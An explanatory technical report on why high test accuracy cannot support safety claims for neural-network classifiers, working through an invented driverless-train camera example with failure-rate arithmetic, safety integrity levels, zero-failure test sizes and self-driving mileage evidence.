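# Why 99.9 percent test accuracy is not enough for safety-critical neural networks

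## What a test score measures and what a safety claim needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "car". Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training program adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, using thousands of pictures that people have labelled. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures that it classifies correctly. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, they must also meet the requirements of functional safety, the branch of engineering that limits how often safety equipment may fail dangerously. High accuracy alone does not meet those requirements. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and Arlat, 2021) starts from the observation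 that even highly accurate classifiers come with no guarantee against failure in operation.

### From pixels to a percentage

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) describe how an image classifier usually works in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A digital image enters the network as a block of whole numbers between 0 and 255, which record the colours of each pixel. The block passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the program picks the class with the highest score. Even a small network for handwritten digits has more than 60,000 weights, so nobody can check its behaviour by reading them.

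Class scores can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into numbers between zero and one that sum to one. If *z*ᵢ is the score of class *i*, its softmax value is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a score of 4 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle", the exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, and the softmax values are about 0.95 and 0.05. People often read these values as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right 95 times in 100 when its output is 0.95. Softmax also preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy.

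To measure accuracy, developers hold back some labelled images from training, run the finished network on them and divide the number of correct answers by the total. An answer is correct if it matches a person's label. Huang and colleagues point out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual engineering sense, and that the standard is whatever a human would call the picture. The misclassification rate is the share of images, drawn from a stated source, to which the network gives the wrong class. It equals one minus accuracy, and *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) defines a classifier's probability of misclassification the same way. The source must be stated because the same network has a different rate on a different supply of images.

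From here on, this report uses an invented example of a driverless train with a forward-facing camera. A network labels each camera image "obstacle" or "clear", ten times a second. The developers tested it on 20,000 held-out images, half with an obstacle on the track and half without. The network got 20 wrong, which gives an accuracy of 99.9 percent and a misclassification rate of 0.001. If the error rate were the same on the railway, the network would mislabel about one image in every thousand, or one every 100 seconds.

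### Which errors are dangerous, and how often they arise

Suppose that in 15 of the 20 errors the network classified an obstacle as "clear", and in the other 5 it classified an empty track as "obstacle". A missed obstacle is a dangerous failure, which is an error that can lead to harm if nothing else in the system corrects it. A false alarm only stops the train unnecessarily. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is safety-critical but mistaking green for red only hurts performance.

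A false alarm that is harmless in one machine can be dangerous in another. On a motorway, a phantom obstacle could make a car brake hard in front of other traffic, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking among the malfunctions in the car industry's most demanding safety category. Accuracy counts all errors equally, and separating the dangerous ones takes more care when there are more classes. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) examines a traffic-camera classifier with random hardware faults, and treats an error as critical when the network mistakes a road user for something less vulnerable. When the faults affected the network's weights, the most common critical error was classifying a pedestrian as a car, which made up about a fifth of all critical cases.

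How often a dangerous failure occurs also depends on what the camera sees. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. It covers how often there is an obstacle, how often it rains, how often the sun stands low over the rails. Combining the profile with the network's behaviour gives the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system fails on a random next input from that profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it for dangerous failures as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

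$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_{x} F(x)\,P(x)$$

Here *F*(*x*) is 1 if input *x* causes a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in use. The formula assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input, and that we can reliably tell whether an answer was a dangerous failure. If *F*(*x*) is instead 1 for every wrong answer, dangerous or not, the sum becomes the probability of misclassification per input, the measure that Zhao and colleagues use for classifiers.

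For the train, the sum reduces to the share of images with an obstacle, multiplied by the share of those that the network misses. The test put the latter at 15 in 10,000, or 0.0015. Two places of work then give:

- Open line, obstacle in 1 percent of images: 0.01 × 0.0015 = 0.000015
- Depot yard, obstacle in 30 percent of images: 0.30 × 0.0015 = 0.00045

The same network's probability of dangerous failure per image is thirty times higher in the yard than on the open line, but its accuracy would fall only from 99.95 to 99.92 percent. This calculation assumes that the network misses the same share of obstacles in both places. It may well miss more in a dim yard full of half-hidden objects, in which case the calculation understates the risk there.

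Measured cases show the same effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested a network that classifies Android apps as malware or harmless. It got 0.77 percent wrong on the original test set, where malware was rare. The researchers built a second test set, taking half from the original data and half from a selection with 80 percent malware. The same network got 2.16 percent of that set wrong, nearly three times the original error rate.

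An ordinary accuracy test therefore estimates the probability of misclassification in use only if the test set represents the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues note that it often doesn't, because developers collect balanced data so that the network learns every class, and they may not yet know the profile or may expect it to change. The train's test set, half obstacles and half clear track, resembles neither the open line nor the yard.

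An assessor also has to choose what counts as a "demand". Zhao insists that an assessment fix its unit first, because a probability per input and a rate per hour are different quantities. One missed image may do no harm if the next, a tenth of a second later, is classified correctly. But if the network misses the same fallen tree in fifty consecutive images, the result is fifty errors and one collision. Neighbouring images look alike, so errors tend to come in runs, and the probability of an error per image cannot simply be used as the probability of missing an object.

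### Reliability and safety

A PFD measures reliability, the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, explains the difference in a column for Communications of the ACM. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe, but the same gun is unsafe in a crowded shopping mall even though it is just as reliable. Her software example is an inertial reference system that caused no trouble in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

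The two properties can even conflict. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* covers wrappers that block a classifier's doubtful answers. A wrapped classifier never gives more correct answers than the same classifier without a wrapper, and may give fewer, but the wrapper blocks many of the wrong answers. This is usually a good trade for a train that can stop when no answer arrives, though a train that stops too often is of little use.

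Leveson holds that probabilistic estimates of safety have nothing to do with reality. She reports that in almost every accident she has studied, the system's risk assessment had ruled that accident out. She attributes accidents to flawed requirements and to interactions between parts that all work as intended. For a classifier, flawed labelling instructions are a kind of flawed requirement. If labellers were told to ignore branches below a certain size, the network could score 100 percent and the train could still hit a branch that derails it.

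This is a strong objection to inferring that a train is safe from a low failure rate in one component, but a weaker objection to using the rate as a warning. A network that misses 15 obstacles in 10,000 fails often enough for the failures to be counted, and whoever relies on it has to explain what happens each time. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate the permitted failure probability in a more defensible way. They begin with a systematic review of the whole vehicle's hazards, then use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, to break the system's safety target down into a limit for the learned component. The limit therefore comes from the safety analysis, and it can still be wrong if the analysis overlooked a hazard.

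### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

Even once a limit is set, not every kind of test can show whether a network meets it. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two purposes of testing software. In debug testing, the tester picks difficult or suspicious inputs to find faults that developers can then repair. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and observes any failures. Zhao calls operational testing "acceptance testing" and compares debug testing to driving practice and acceptance testing to a driving exam. An instructor may make a learner repeat the hardest junction in town, but the number of mistakes there is a poor guide to how the learner drives in an average week.

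The number of faults in a program is an equally poor guide to its failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

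Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods of choosing which test inputs to label, both for finding a neural network's errors and for estimating its accuracy. They selected 50 to 200 inputs at a time across 22 classification settings that covered handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps. The method that found the most errors ranks inputs by their distance from the training data. On average, it exposed 105 errors in 125 inputs. Accuracy on those inputs differed from the network's accuracy on the full test set by 73 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for random selection.

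An accuracy estimate within two percentage points would be good enough for many purposes, but not for a safety claim. One of the digit networks had a true misclassification rate of 1.32 percent. Random selection found one error on average and misjudged the network's accuracy by 1.28 points, so the uncertainty was about as large as the error rate. Random sampling removes the bias towards hard cases, but small random samples provide very little information about rare errors.

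Testers can use the same tests to find faults and estimate a failure rate if they keep track of how likely each input was to be selected. Zhao describes importance sampling, in which the tester picks failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use and then weights each result to correct for this. Zhang and colleagues base their figures on plain accuracy on the selected inputs, without any such correction. Fault-finding is still useful even though it measures rates badly. Developers of the train's network should seek out images with fog, glare and people in dark clothing, but they cannot report the share of errors on those images, or a clean result on easy ones, as the train's failure rate.

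### Three gaps between the score and the claim

A safety claim for the train would specify a stretch of line, a range of speeds and weather, and a type of failure. It would then state an upper limit on the probability of missing an obstacle and the confidence in that limit. The test score of 99.9 percent does not support such a claim because it allows too high an error rate, rests on too little evidence, and comes from images that do not adequately represent those conditions.

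The permitted rate is usually far smaller than one in a thousand. Lohn calculated that at ten images a second, the pace of the train's camera, even a limit of one failure in a thousand hours requires an accuracy of 0.99999997. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes a classifier that fails once in 100 million images and is still unusable in a car that may fail only once in a billion.

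The lower the permitted error rate, the more evidence is needed to show that a network meets it. Twenty errors in 20,000 images are enough to estimate the train's misclassification rate at about one in a thousand. A better network that made no errors on the same images might have a true rate of one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million, and the test result would not show which.

The test images also differ from what the train will encounter. Lohn notes that held-out test images almost always come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, places and seasons. The train will run through winters and past building sites that nobody photographed. Another million test images from the same collection would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but only for the conditions in that collection.

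## From accuracy to failures per hour

The camera on the driverless train delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a misclassification rate of 0.001, the network labels 36 of them wrongly in an average hour. A safety assessor needs a different figure, the hourly rate of dangerous errors that nothing else in the system corrects. Getting there takes two more factors:

$$h = n \times m \times d \times u$$

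Here *n* is the number of images per hour, *m* the misclassification rate, *d* the share of errors that are dangerous, and *u* the chance that nothing else corrects a dangerous error. The assessor compares the result, *h*, with the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate of a hazardous event that the safety assessment allows.

### Which of the 36 errors count

In the train's test, 15 of the 20 errors were missed obstacles, which suggests a *d* of 0.75 and 27 dangerous errors an hour. But half of the test images contained an obstacle, and on the open line only 1 percent do. The network missed 0.0015 of the obstacles in the test and raised a false alarm on 0.0005 of the images without one. On the open line, those shares give:

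- Missed obstacles: 36,000 × 0.01 × 0.0015 = 0.54 an hour
- False alarms: 36,000 × 0.99 × 0.0005 = 17.8 an hour

So *m* falls to about 0.0005 and *d* to about 0.03, and the network makes a dangerous error every 111 minutes. In the depot yard, where 30 percent of images contain an obstacle, it makes 16.2 dangerous errors an hour, or about one every four minutes.

The last factor, *u*, depends on the rest of the train. If a radar detects 99 of every 100 obstacles that the network misses, *u* is 0.01 and *h* on the open line is 0.0054, or one uncorrected error every 185 hours.

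Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a more cautious version of this calculation. They would replace the measured error rate with a statistical upper bound on the true error rate, then carry that bound through the hazard analysis to the tolerable hazard rate. They would also include failures of the computer that runs the network, which the formula above leaves out. They concede that the bounds available for deep networks are still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

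### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic equipment. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level has one band for equipment that rarely has to act and another for equipment that works all the time. IEC (2003) uses the same bands in IEC 61511-1, the version for chemical plants and other process industries:

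| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly upper limit as an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years |

Tables in secondary sources often reduce each SIL band to a single number. For example, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* lists 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for SIL 4. That is the band's upper limit, which the band excludes, so a device that fails at exactly that rate belongs in SIL 3.

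The train's camera belongs in the hourly column. Under *Control systems*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, equipment that has to act more than once a year needs a failure rate per hour. Abrahamsen (2010) contrasts a shut-off valve deep in an oil well, which stays open until an emergency, with the brakes of a car. A camera whose network answers 36,000 times an hour is much closer to the brakes. The train's rate of 0.0054 per hour is 540 times the upper limit of SIL 1. A developer who used the per-demand column instead might think that 99.9 percent accuracy earns a respectable grade, because a failure probability of 0.001 falls within SIL 2 there.

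The two columns roughly agree. The per-demand limits look lenient because they apply to devices that rarely face a demand. A year has 8,760 hours, so a device that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten averages about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, close to the upper per-hour limit for SIL 1.

### Cars, aircraft and software

Car makers follow a separate standard, ISO 26262, which has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. According to Lohn, an assessor grades a malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how likely the situation is to arise, and how easily someone could keep control. A malfunction is rated ASIL D only if it gets the worst grade on all three, and one grade better on any of them lowers it to ASIL C. Lohn gives losing a front or rear camera as an example of an ASIL B failure, but he expects some systems to move to higher levels as automation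 leaves fewer drivers able to step in.

Lohn attaches approximate hourly failure rates to the levels, though he admits that reducing the levels to failure rates does not do the standards justice. His automotive rates begin at about one failure in a million hours, and his aviation rates run from one in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion for the most critical. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. Its aviation figures are 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for the whole aircraft and 10⁻⁹ for each key component.

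Some standards don't assign a failure probability to software. Electronic parts fail at random, so engineers can count the failures and estimate a rate. A software error is systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce it every time, in every copy of the program. Lohn quotes the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which describes determining the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best". The aviation software standard, DO-178C, contains a similar warning. According to Kaindl and Kramer, ISO 26262 includes no explicit probability estimate for software, and the software part of IEC 61508 doesn't require one. ISO 26262 relies instead on rigorous development to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

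A neural network fits badly into this arrangement. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that a network can give wrong answers even if its developers follow every step of a reliable process, because it generalises from a finite set of examples. In their reading, current functional-safety standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing a safety requirement. The developers of the train's network are worse off than those who wrote the door-control software, because they have measured an error rate and cannot plausibly claim that good process has made it negligible.

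A failure rate still makes sense for a network, even though its errors are systematic. The train meets fog, branches and low sun at unpredictable times, so a fixed weakness in the network produces failures at unpredictable times.

### The accuracy that ten images a second require

The conversion also works backwards, from an hourly limit to the accuracy that a network would need. Morikawa and Matsubara take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety sensors:

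$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

*P* is the required probability that an output is acceptable, *L* is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* is the number of demands per hour. For a limit of one failure in a thousand hours and a camera that takes ten images a second, *L*/*D* is 0.001/36,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting this from 1 gives the required accuracy of 0.99999997, which Lohn calculated in 2020. He chose one failure in a thousand hours because it is the lowest aviation level on his scale. The upper limit of SIL 1 is a hundred times stricter and would require an accuracy of 0.9999999997.

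The demand rate matters as much as the limit. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara quote a ready-made requirement of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ from the same specification. If *L* is the upper limit of SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ per hour, this corresponds to four demands an hour. Applying it to every image from the train's camera would allow 9,000 times as many failures per hour as the limit permits.

For comparison, Lohn used the best results of the time on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first choice, was in the upper 80s. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among the five highest scores, was in the upper 90s. At those error rates, a classifier would have to wait more than ten hours between images to meet the limit of one failure in a thousand hours on the top-5 measure, and more than a hundred hours on the top-1 measure.

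By 2024, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* put the best top-5 accuracy at about 99 percent. At ten images a second, a network with that accuracy would still make 360 errors an hour, which is 360,000 times Lohn's limit. Top-5 accuracy is also a generous measure for a machine that must act on one answer. The train's network has only two classes, so any network doing its task would have a top-5 accuracy of 100 percent.

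ImageNet contains many more kinds of object than a train needs to recognise, so a network with a narrower task may do much better. The invented train network does, with one error per thousand images, but that rate is still 36,000 times Lohn's limit if every misclassified image counts as a failure.

### Fifty wrong images and one fallen tree

Counting every wrong image as a failure is too crude, because errors on neighbouring images tend to come in runs.

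Suppose each obstacle stays in view for five seconds, or 50 images. On the open line, 360 images an hour show an obstacle, which makes 7.2 obstacles an hour. A well-kept railway would have fewer, but this rate keeps the arithmetic simple. The network mislabels 0.54 of those 360 images on average. If it always misses an obstacle in all 50 images or in none, it misses 0.54/50, or 0.0108, obstacles an hour, which is one every 93 hours. Counting each mislabelled image as a separate hazard would make the hazard rate 50 times too high.

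The same dependence can make a safeguard useless. Suppose the train can still stop in time if the network recognises the obstacle in any of the first three images. If errors were independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing all three would be 0.0015³, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. With 7.2 obstacles an hour, the train would fail to brake for one about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is inside the SIL 3 band. If every miss instead lasts as long as the obstacle is in view, the second and third images don't help, and the rate is 0.0108 an hour, more than 400,000 times higher with the same accuracy per image.

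Reality probably lies in between. The next table assumes that some share of the misses persist for the whole approach and that the rest strike images independently:

| Share of misses that persist | Obstacles missed in all three images, per hour | Compared with the SIL bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | within SIL 3 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | just outside SIL 1 |
| 1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 times the SIL 1 limit |
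| All | 1.1 × 10⁻² | about 1,100 times the SIL 1 limit |

Even if 999 of every 1,000 misses were momentary, the remaining persistent misses would determine how often the system fails. The developers cannot measure the share of misses that persist with their test of 20,000 separate images. They would have to run the network on recordings of whole approaches and count the obstacles it missed rather than the images.

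If the train brakes on a single "obstacle" answer, wrong answers on empty track would stop it about 18 times an hour, assuming they are isolated. Requiring two "obstacle" answers out of three would remove most of these stops. But if errors are independent, it would also raise the chance of missing an obstacle to about 3 × 0.0015² and the hourly rate to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,000 times higher than before. Neither rule helps with a tree that the network misses every time.

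### Other safeguards, harmless errors and human drivers

As Lohn notes, a classifier does not have to meet the whole system's target alone, because integrity levels apply to functions of a system and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. Under ISO 26262, two sufficiently independent ASIL B components can together serve an ASIL D function. IEC similarly allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system to share a SIL 3 function.

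Other safeguards lower *u* in the calculation. If the network misses 0.0108 obstacles an hour and the radar catches 99 in 100 of them, the rate falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, still 11 times the SIL 1 limit. To get below that limit, the other safeguards must let through fewer than one in 1,080 of the obstacles that the network misses, or fewer than one in 10,800 for SIL 2. At that point, the argument for the train's safety is mainly about the radar. The radar's catch rate of 99 in 100 must also hold for the particular obstacles that the network misses, and heavy snow could hide a tree from both sensors.

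Dividing a target among parts can also make the limit for each part stricter. If any one of a hundred aircraft components can bring the aircraft down, and each fails once in a billion hours, together they use up the whole aircraft's allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The IEC standard also limits how much risk reduction an assessor can attribute to ordinary equipment. In a process plant, a control system that does not conform to the standard may be counted as reducing risk by less than a factor of ten. If an assessor treated the train's network the same way, the same limit would apply whatever its test score.

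Engineers can also change the conditions in which the train operates. Lohn gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry regions. For the train, a fence that cut the share of open-line images with an obstacle from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would reduce *h* a hundredfold. To get the same reduction by retraining, the developers would have to raise the share of obstacles that the network recognises from 99.85 to 99.9985 percent.

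Many errors may also not be catastrophic, as *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* concedes. This would lower *d*, which Lohn's calculation in effect sets to one. If only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the accuracy needed for his limit would drop from 0.99999997 to 0.99997. The 99.9 percent network would still make 36 times too many errors. A low *d* on the open line also does not apply in the yard, where more than half of the errors are missed obstacles.

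People make mistakes too. Lohn notes that ImageNet classifiers already outperform humans, and grants that demanding one error in a million images may be unfair. But whether machines beat people depends on the conditions. In tests he cites, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 got 3.1 percent of words wrong on one set of clearly read newspaper text, where people got 5.0 percent wrong. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.6 percent wrong and people got 11.8 percent wrong.

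The human error rate may change the tolerable hazard rate, though it does not change the network's own *h*. If human drivers hit an obstacle once in a million hours, a railway might accept the same from a machine. Comparing error rates on single photographs cannot establish the human rate, because a driver watches a continuous scene and can slow down when unsure. Current practice also does not settle what is tolerable. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects to the standard's definition of tolerable risk, which depends on the current values of society. He argues that, read literally, the definition would make any country's roads safe at whatever number of deaths its people accept.

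Railways and airlines have also had a century to adapt their safety procedures to people. They train operators, test them, and withdraw their licences when performance declines. Lohn adds that differences between people give some protection against a whole fleet failing at once. One driver may overlook a new kind of maintenance trolley that the next driver notices. If 500 trains run the same network and it cannot recognise the trolley, all 500 are at risk from the day the trolley goes into use.

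## How many test images a low failure rate requires

Suppose the developers of the driverless train retrain their network, test it on 20,000 new images and find no errors. They can claim only that its true misclassification rate is below a limit that depends on how many images they tested.

### A test without errors

If a network misclassifies each image with probability *p*, and errors are independent of one another, it gets *n* images right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the developers need enough images to push that probability down to 5 percent:

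$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The formula gives 2,995 images for a limit of one error in a thousand images, and about 30 million for a limit of one in ten million.

The train's 20,000 clean images therefore support an upper limit on the error rate of about one in 6,700. Only half of them show an obstacle, so the limit for missed obstacles is about one in 3,300. On the open line, where the camera takes 360 images of obstacles an hour, a network with that error rate would make a dangerous error every nine hours on average.

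The 95 percent describes the test procedure, which a network with a true error rate of *p* or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. The developers can't conclude from a pass alone that this particular network has a 95 percent chance of having an error rate below *p*, because that also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

A network is also likely to pass only if its true failure rate is far below the limit. At half the limit, it finishes the test without an error only about 22 percent of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it passes about 74 percent of the time.

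The camera takes 30 million images in 35 days, but the formula requires independent tests. If the network gets each obstacle either right or wrong for the whole approach, the developers have to count approaches instead of images. With 7.2 obstacles an hour and a radar that catches 99 of every 100 obstacles the network misses, the SIL 1 limit allows the network to miss one obstacle in 7,200. Showing that the network meets this limit takes about 21,600 approaches without a miss, and the SIL 3 limit takes about 2.16 million. The approaches must also come from the operational profile.

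Developers can make a network pass a zero-failure test by changing its decision threshold. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. Developers set the threshold just above the highest age that the software assigns to any under-18 in the test, so that it catches all of them. They then measure what share of adults get through without a manual check. In simulations with 60, 600 and 1,500 under-18s, 82, 71 and 77 percent of adults got through, respectively. The share was lowest in the simulation with 600 because of a single outlier.

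The train's developers could similarly lower the score at which the network reports an obstacle, and accept more false alarms. But Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who treat the formula as a rule of thumb, warn that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is. A proper claim of reliability would need a second set of images that were not used to set the threshold.

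### Ten errors in 10,000 images, and the labels behind them

When a test does produce errors, the developers can calculate a confidence interval, a range of true error rates that fit the result. Ten errors in 10,000 images give a measured rate of 0.1 percent and a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, only 2.5 percent of such tests would produce ten or more errors, and if it were at the upper end, only 2.5 percent would produce ten or fewer. Two networks that both score 99.9 percent on 10,000 images could therefore have true error rates that differ by more than a factor of three.

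The original train network missed 15 obstacles in 10,000. The interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.08 to 0.25 percent, so its estimated 0.54 dangerous errors an hour on the open line could be as low as about 0.3 or as high as about 0.9.

A test for a low failure rate can continue after the network makes an error, but it then needs more images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the exact test for any number of observed failures. By that calculation, claiming an error rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,740 images if the network gets one wrong, and about 6,290 if it gets two wrong.

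These calculations assume that the labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, including about 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set and 0.15 percent in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even MNIST's rate is higher than the 0.1 percent error rate of a network with 99.9 percent accuracy. If such a network classified the mislabelled digits correctly, its measured error rate would be about 0.25 percent.

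Wrong labels can also hide errors. If a labeller overlooks a grey branch on grey ballast and the network overlooks it too, the test counts the network's answer as correct. Developers usually recheck images where the network and the label disagree, which doesn't reveal mistakes that the network and the labeller share.

Carefully labelling 30 million images at five seconds each would take about 42,000 hours, and getting a second opinion on each image would double that. Even if only one label in a million were wrong, the labelling errors would produce about 30 apparent failures in a test that allows none.

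### The arguments of 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were used in safety equipment. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, the computer would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

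At ten inputs a second, the same rate as the train's camera, the requirement is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this failure rate takes about 10¹⁵ error-free tests.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. The fitted trend predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Even if the trend continued, finding the last fault would take 340,000 years, so the method wouldn't save enough time.

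Their figures in years assume that testing runs no faster than real operation. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month but takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Image classifiers can also process stored pictures much faster than a camera takes them. At a million images a second, 10¹⁵ tests would take more than 30 years, and somebody would still have to collect and label the images.

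Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the evidence. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program and watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is then

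$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the program even odds of surviving another 1,000. To be 95 percent sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the observer must have seen 19,000 failure-free hours. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust the program. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to establish a median of a million hours essentially has to believe in that median before testing begins.

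They then looked for reasons to hold such a belief. If a development method has produced *n* good systems in *n* attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being good. After ten successes, this leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system is not good. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network changes many of its weights at once, so a test that the old version passed without failures is even weaker evidence about the new one.

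Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone exchanges that had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but the evidence came from many copies in operation, after the decision to use them. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and how answers are judged had become more important. For a classifier, those doubts concern the images and labels.

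IEC 61508 does not solve this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Self-driving miles

Self-driving car testing is the largest attempt so far to gather this evidence on the road. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They expected this to take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, and concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

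The low end of that range comes from the zero-failure rule. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost that far. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million since the end of March. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and 53.5 million in San Francisco up to December 2025. At its recent rate of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would cover the low end of the RAND range in little more than a year, but a hundred billion miles would take 500 years.

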